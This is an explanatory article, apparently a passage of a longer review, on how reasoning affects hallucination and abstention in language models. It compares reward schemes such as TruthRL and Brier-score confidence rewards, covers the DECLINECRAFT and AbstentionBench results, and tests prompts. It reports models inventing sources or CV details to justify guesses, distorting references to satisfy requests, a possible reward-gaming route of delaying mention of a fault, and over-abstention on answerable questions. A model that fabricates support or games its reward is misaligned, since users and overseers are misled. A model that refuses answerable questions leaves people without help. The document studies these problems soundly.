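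Niimi concludes that reasoning replaces honest rule-breaking with distortion. The results in the table are more favorable, especially for GPT-5.2. Its rule-breaking fell by 61.6 points, while real journal articles rose by 52.8 points and distorted or invented papers by 8.8. Gemini's rule-breaking fell by 40 points, while real articles rose by 28 and false ones by 12. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 also gave more records with fully accurate details, but Gemini gave fewer. In both models, reasoning would have helped someone who could use only journal articles, but left someone who cared only that the papers existed slightly worse off.

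The evidence for more distortion is also weaker than it would be with 250 independent records. The records came from 25 lists, and a model that starts distorting records in one list may distort several, but Niimi treated each record as independent in the significance tests. The rise in invented papers for GPT-5.2, from 20 to 27, could easily be chance. Niimi didn't examine the reasoning traces, so the results don't show whether the models recalled where a paper had appeared and then changed it, or recalled it incorrectly.

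Lu and colleagues tested a model on 863 questions that contained false statements. The model consistently gave a false answer to 484 of them and consistently rejected the error in only 92. Even in the traces that led to false answers, it corrected or rejected about three quarters of the planted errors. But it also added about five false claims of its own, some of which supported the false statements in the question.

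Thinking doesn't always make a model follow instructions more closely. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that thinking lowered the share of prompts on which Qwen3 models followed instructions by 0.6 to 3.5 points. Three of four models in Tencent's Hunyuan family improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points. Pressure to comply may therefore explain distortion in some models but not others.

### Telling the causes apart

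A trace can suggest why a model answered, but a test that changes one thing at a time is better evidence.

| Possible cause | What a reader would see | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a stored fact | Related facts that prove correct, or very little content, followed by an answer | Replace the trace with filler of the same length, then with its facts alone, and see whether the answer remains |
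| Invented support for a guess | One candidate that keeps returning, with claimed sources and growing confidence | Restart the trace just before and just after the first invented detail, many times each |
| A larger token budget | A shorter trace that stops in the middle of a plan, at or near its limit | Let the interrupted trace continue |
| Pressure to satisfy the request | Repeated attention to the user's conditions, and facts that change to fit them | Remove the condition, or allow a partial answer, and keep the amount of thinking the same |

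The filler test can also separate the first two causes. If gpt-oss-20b still answered 2005 after "Let me think." repeated many times, it wouldn't have needed the invented CV or website to reach that answer. If it declined after the filler but answered after its own trace, the content of the trace would have caused the answer.

Reading a trace alone is less reliable, partly because the trace may list much the same facts whatever the model then decides. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested eight models on 200 factual questions and found that the factual argument changed little with the model's decision, while expressions of confidence were a weak but real signal of it.

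The results of editing a trace by hand can be hard to interpret. When Lu and colleagues edited false claims in traces about internet standards, the false outcome disappeared in only 22.5% of cases. The model may have been going to reach the same answer without those claims, or it may have ignored a correction it wouldn't have written itself. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that such edits had small and unstable effects on models' decisions compared with resampling, in which the experimenter keeps the trace up to a certain point and lets the model write the rest again many times.

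Macar and colleagues didn't test factual recall, but their method would suit the Mylopoulos question, and anyone can download gpt-oss-20b to try it. An experimenter could cut the high-effort trace just before the sentence that first mentions the CV, generate 100 new endings, and count how often the model declines to answer, then do the same from just after that sentence. If the model declined in 60 of the first set and 20 of the second, the sentence would have lowered abstention by 40 percentage points. The model might invent the same CV entry again in some of the first 100 endings, which would hide part of the sentence's effect. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure how many times the experimenter must resample before a claim stops coming back, and compare outcomes when it is fully absent.

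## Training and prompting a reasoning model to abstain

An invented CV entry in a trace does harm only if the model then gives an answer, and developers can influence whether it does by changing what training rewards or by changing the prompt. Both methods can raise abstention by tens of percentage points, but the model often also abstains on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

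### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues explain false answers in two parts. The first concerns the base model, which has only learned to continue text. Judging whether a given date is someone's birthday is in a sense easier than producing the right date, so a model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will also produce false ones. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

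The second part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a model's best guess always scores higher on average than "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains a false claim.

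Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually rewards models using the same scoring rule as these benchmarks, even if developers use the benchmarks themselves only to compare finished versions. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward treats a lucky guess like a confident right answer, and an abstention like a wrong answer.

The pressure to guess is weaker on the hardest questions than this suggests. Training reinforces only attempts that score above the average for the same question, so if every attempt is wrong or declined, all score zero and the model learns nothing. The pressure comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right. If it makes 16 attempts and gets 1 right, 10 wrong and 5 declined, answering earns an average of 1/11 of a point and declining earns nothing, so training favors answering. The habit can spread to questions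 that the model has no chance of getting right. Shi and colleagues found that training on solvable mathematics problems made models stop declining factual questions that nobody can answer.

The argument also doesn't predict how often a given model will abstain. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined far more SimpleQA questions than o4-mini, although both are reasoning models. Developers can offset the pressure to guess in other stages of training. Incentives alone also can't explain why switching on thinking made GPT-5 mini decline more often and Gemini 2.5 Flash less often, since each model had the same training in both modes.

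Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, already penalize wrong answers, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to change, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software. They also want each question to include the penalty for a wrong answer, so that one model can adapt to every test. When penalties are hidden, a model that abstains more will do better on some tests and a model that guesses more will do better on others.

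### A reward with three outcomes

The simplest remedy is to score a wrong answer lower than no answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when *q*, the model's chance of being right, is above 50%.

This works without the model calculating *q*, because training compares the model's attempts at the same question. The table shows how a declined attempt scores relative to the average of four attempts at one question. The two-way reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

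| Four attempts | Declined attempt, two-way reward | Declined attempt, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 right, 1 declined | 0.75 below average | 0.75 below average |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 declined | 0.25 below average | 0.25 above average |
| 3 wrong, 1 declined | Equal to the average | 0.75 above average |

The three-way reward encourages the model to abstain when its wrong attempts outnumber its right ones, and discourages abstaining when the model usually answers correctly. The two-way reward never encourages abstaining.

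Wei, Yang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SimpleQA) trained two ordinary chat models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Their two-way reward gave −1 instead of 0 for both wrong and declined answers, which has the same effect because training depends only on the differences in reward between attempts. These are the average percentages across the four sets when the models had no documents to consult. The declined column is the remainder.

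| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-way reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, two-way reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 16% |

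The two-way reward almost eliminated abstention, as expected from the incentive argument. Llama's share of wrong answers was 43 percentage points lower with the three-way reward than with the two-way reward, and its share of right answers was 6 points lower. The two-way reward therefore led Llama to answer an additional 48% or so of the questions, but only 12% of those extra answers were right, compared with 15% for Qwen.

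The drop in right answers was larger on some datasets. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen declined 91% of the questions after three-way training, and its share of right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. When the models could consult retrieved documents, the drop sometimes disappeared. With these documents, Llama's wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

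Several results suggest that the models learned more than a general reluctance to answer. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method got right, Llama trained with the three-way reward declined 84.5%, whereas the version with the two-way reward answered wrongly nearly every time. On school mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the three-way version declined only 2.7% of the problems and got slightly more right than before. A model trained with a rival method declined 91% of the same problems. That method sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabeled the question "I don't know" if none was right, and taught the model to imitate the labels.

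Developers can also change the reward for declining. If declining earns *r* points, answering pays only when *q* is above (1 + *r*)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values of *r* with Llama on CRAG, with retrieved documents:

| Reward for declining | Break-even chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
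| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that zero is the best reward for declining to answer, but they scored the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same rule that a reward of zero trains for. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score 3.1 and the model trained with a reward of zero would score −1.6. The best reward for declining therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

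When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the training answers with a simple rule-based check, Llama learned to decline 96% of the questions and got almost none right. If a check marks many right answers as wrong, a model can earn more reward by declining than by answering. Developers who use this reward for factual questions therefore need a grader that recognizes a right answer in different wording.

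TruthRL started from chat models rather than models that already wrote long reasoning traces. It shows that reinforcement learning can teach abstention on factual questions, but a model with a longer trace might also learn to use it to justify answering when it should abstain. Wei, Yang and colleagues tested three ways of adding a reward for good reasoning, and none improved on the simple rule.

### A reward for honest confidence

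Another approach lets the model answer every question but rewards it for stating an accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues had a model reason, answer, and then give a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Its reward was

*a* − (*c* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities.

A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one costs 0.81. With 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one costs only 0.01. If the answer's true chance of being right is *q*, the average reward works out to

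*q*² − (*c* − *q*)².

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right, so overstating or understating that chance loses points. The first term grows with *q*, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some other scoring rules would fail here. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average reward of about −0.19, while an answer that is certainly wrong and given with zero confidence would earn 0. A model could then score better by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the Brier score, because its penalty is never more than 1.

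The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally come with two paragraphs each containing the necessary facts. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, including SimpleQA. In the table, lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

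| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

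After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The confidence reward improved this on subjects the training hadn't covered, and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than 1 point. The difference is partly because the ordinary version wasn't trained to state its confidence. The classifier is a fairer comparison because it was a second model trained specifically to predict whether the first one was right.

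The improvement is still modest for someone who wants the model to decline the right questions. A model that stated 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer would have almost perfect calibration, an AUROC of 0.5 and an average Brier score of 0.24, compared with the trained model's Brier score of 0.21. Calibration error therefore fell mostly because the model lowered its confidence to match its accuracy, and less because it learned which answers to doubt.

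Preparing the model for this training can also reduce its accuracy. Before training on mathematics problems, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned one version of the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. That version had the best calibration, but its accuracy in other subjects dropped significantly. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier score and has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

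This reward doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know", because an honest guess with a 5% chance of being right still earns slightly more than zero. So a developer has to add a rule that withholds answers below some confidence, or show the confidence to the user. But one trained model can then serve users with different thresholds, whereas TruthRL fixes the threshold during training.

### A reward for stopping early

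A reasoning model generates much of its text about a faulty question after detecting the fault. In September 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether rewarding models for stopping at that point would make them abstain more often.

They first ran seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions. Half came from AbstentionBench and half from a set of school mathematics problems, some of which lacked a necessary number. In the prompt, they warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop reasoning as soon as they noticed. All seven did worse on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and their reasoning traces on the unanswerable ones were at least as long. The models first mentioned missing information within about the first quarter of the trace but continued reasoning.

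People behaved differently in an experiment with 83 participants and 24 of the questions, showing no clear difference in response time between answerable and unanswerable questions. But the participants saw examples of both kinds first, and the study measured only how long they took, not how they reasoned.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions, which are trained to follow requests without a long reasoning trace. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of four of the six pairs, while the reasoning models were better at answering. The researchers attribute this difference to reasoning training. However, their main statistic is the gap between the two skills, which also widens when a model improves only at answering. One pair also matched R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though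 DeepSeek had started from the base model.

They then trained four models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, on a mix of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. For a trace of *n* sentences that first mentions missing information in sentence *k*, the reward was

0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*,

where *a* is 1 for a right answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. If the trace never mentions missing information, the last term is zero.

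A model that notices a missing price in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then correctly abstains earns 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. It would have earned about 0.92 if it had abstained after sentence 12, and 0.125 if it had written all 40 sentences and then invented a price. A model could also raise its reward by waiting longer to mention the fault. The researchers checked for this and found that the models mostly shortened their traces instead.

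The training shortened traces by 44% on average. It raised abstention recall by 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's results section, or 14.7% according to its abstract. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points, compared with 9 points under a simpler penalty on total trace length.

The shorter traces probably weren't what raised abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues also trained models with a plain reward that paid only for right answers and justified abstentions. Their traces on unanswerable questions stayed almost as long as before, at 1,170 tokens compared with 1,261, but abstention still rose. On AbstentionBench it rose further than with the efficiency reward:

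| Training of the 4B models | Abstention recall, subjective or false-premise questions | Abstention recall, other questions | Accuracy, subjective or false-premise sets | Accuracy, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Efficiency reward | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Plain reward | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |

The accuracy columns refer to answerable questions from the same kinds of set. Rewarding justified abstentions seems to have caused most of the improvement, as in Shi and colleagues' mix of solvable and unsolvable problems. The efficiency reward saved tokens and preserved more right answers, but produced fewer abstentions. None of these rewards gives a model credit for abstaining when it can't recall a fact, such as an award winner's name.

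The study also retested the probe from Liu and colleagues, which interrupts a reasoning trace when the model's internal activity suggests that a question is unanswerable. With this prompt alone, Qwen3-4B abstained on 79.4% of the unanswerable questions. With the probe added, it abstained on 79.2% of them and declined 33% of the answerable ones. The efficiency reward raised abstention on unanswerable questions to 83.4%, and the model declined 18% of the answerable ones.

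### More caution or better judgment

A model that abstains more after training may have become better at recognizing when it lacks the information to answer, or only more reluctant to answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) can help distinguish the two. It tests models on 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft* and lets them search a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025, which covers 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about later additions, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives. The old wiki lists leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, so models can find plenty of related text but not the answer.

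Thakur and colleagues tested three small models that their developers had fine-tuned to abstain. The two Trust-Align models, which differ in size, were trained to answer only from the documents they are given. Abstain-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and explain what is missing. The table compares these models with the Qwen models they were built on and with two larger models. Every model was given five passages from the wiki. Accuracy is measured over all answerable questions, and attempt rates marked "about" are calculated from the published accuracies.

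| Model | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |
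| Gemma 4 31B, thinking off | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |

Trust-Align 3B scored very well on correct abstentions, but it also declined more than half of the questions that the wiki could answer. Whether it declined a question depended little on whether its answer would have been right. On the answerable questions it declined, the original Qwen model had an accuracy of 43%, not far below its overall 49%. On the questions Trust-Align did attempt, its accuracy was 52%, compared with Qwen's 50% on its own attempts.

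Qwen did better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Its correct abstention reached 89% while it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. If it had reached that same 43.6% by declining extra questions at random, its correct abstention would have been about 71%.

Any model will abstain more if it needs stronger evidence to answer, but it then loses some right answers along with the wrong ones. Improving this trade-off means abstaining correctly more often without attempting fewer answerable questions. Retrieval did this in the same study. Averaged over 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, giving models the wiki passages raised correct abstention from 17% to 56% and attempts at answerable questions from 91% to 97%. Letting the models search up to two more times then lowered correct abstention to 46%, with almost no gain in accuracy.

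Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for abstention moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and attempting answers without improving it, because none of their fine-tuned models clearly beat the best results among the other models they tested. But Qwen2.5-3B was far below those results before fine-tuning. Gemma 3 27B, for example, attempted about as many answerable questions and correctly abstained on 71% of the unanswerable ones. The comparison with larger models therefore doesn't settle whether fine-tuning improved the small one.

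Abstain-R1 offers a better check because it also tests the original Qwen model with the fine-tuned model's prompt. The prompt alone raised correct abstention by 40 points and lowered attempts by about 22. Fine-tuning then raised correct abstention by another 12 points and lowered attempts by less than 3. This looks like a real improvement from fine-tuning, though a much smaller one than the overall rise from 35.7% to 87.7% suggests. Confirming it would require running both models with several prompts that demand different levels of certainty and comparing their abstention at equal attempt rates.

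The test also differed from the training of both kinds of model. It allowed answers from memory as well as from the documents, whereas Trust-Align trained models to use only the documents, and Abstain-R1's training included no documents. The results therefore show how well the training transfers, not how well it works in the setting it was designed for.

Without the wiki, switching on thinking also significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. The average fall was 14 points. Many of the lost abstentions became denials that the item or feature existed. Over all 13 models, thinking turned 372 abstentions into denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. With the wiki, the average effect was close to zero, because thinking raised correct abstention in the Qwen3 models and lowered it in most of the others. Denials still occurred, as when Qwen3 32B, with thinking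 on and passages from the wiki, said that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide no protection.

The judge that Tsvilodub and colleagues used counts correcting a false premise as abstaining, which is appropriate when someone asks about leopards with wings. If a developer used the same judge to train a model on questions about new products or laws, the judge could reward the model for denying that they exist. To avoid this, the judge would need to check whether the model had grounds for the denial.

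### What a prompt can do

Prompting is much cheaper than training and can have just as large an effect, as the 40-point jump from Abstain-R1's prompt shows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, raised abstention on AbstentionBench without much loss of precision. They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, which they see as an inability to reason about uncertainty. A prompt can tell a model to mention missing information it has noticed, but this doesn't help when the model can't tell that information is missing.

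Some instructions make models decline far too often, as Zhao and colleagues found with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Thakur and colleagues gave models a single passage for each question and told them to use only that passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the study's usual prompt, which allows answers from memory. Part of the problem was that the passage often didn't contain the answer, so a model that followed the instruction had to decline even when it knew the answer.

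The confidence threshold and penalty that Kalai and colleagues want stated in tests could also make users' instructions more precise. Users could then ask for more caution about a drug dose than about a film title. This works only if the model can adjust its behavior to the threshold. A tester can check by asking the same questions with thresholds of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. As the threshold rises, the model should attempt fewer questions, and the answers it stops giving should mostly be the less reliable ones. If its answers hardly change, it is ignoring the threshold. If it declines more questions but its remaining answers are no more accurate, it has become more cautious without getting better at choosing which questions to answer.

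The same test would help with released models whose training is hard to infer from their scores. Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience could come from a heavy penalty for wrong answers during reinforcement learning or from fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know". The model might also be unusually responsive to the test's prompt, which states that declining is better than a wrong answer. If its guessing rate stayed low without that instruction, the caution would come from training and should carry over to products that don't include it. Testers would also need to measure over-abstention, for example by asking the model for its best guess on every question it had declined and counting how many guesses were right.
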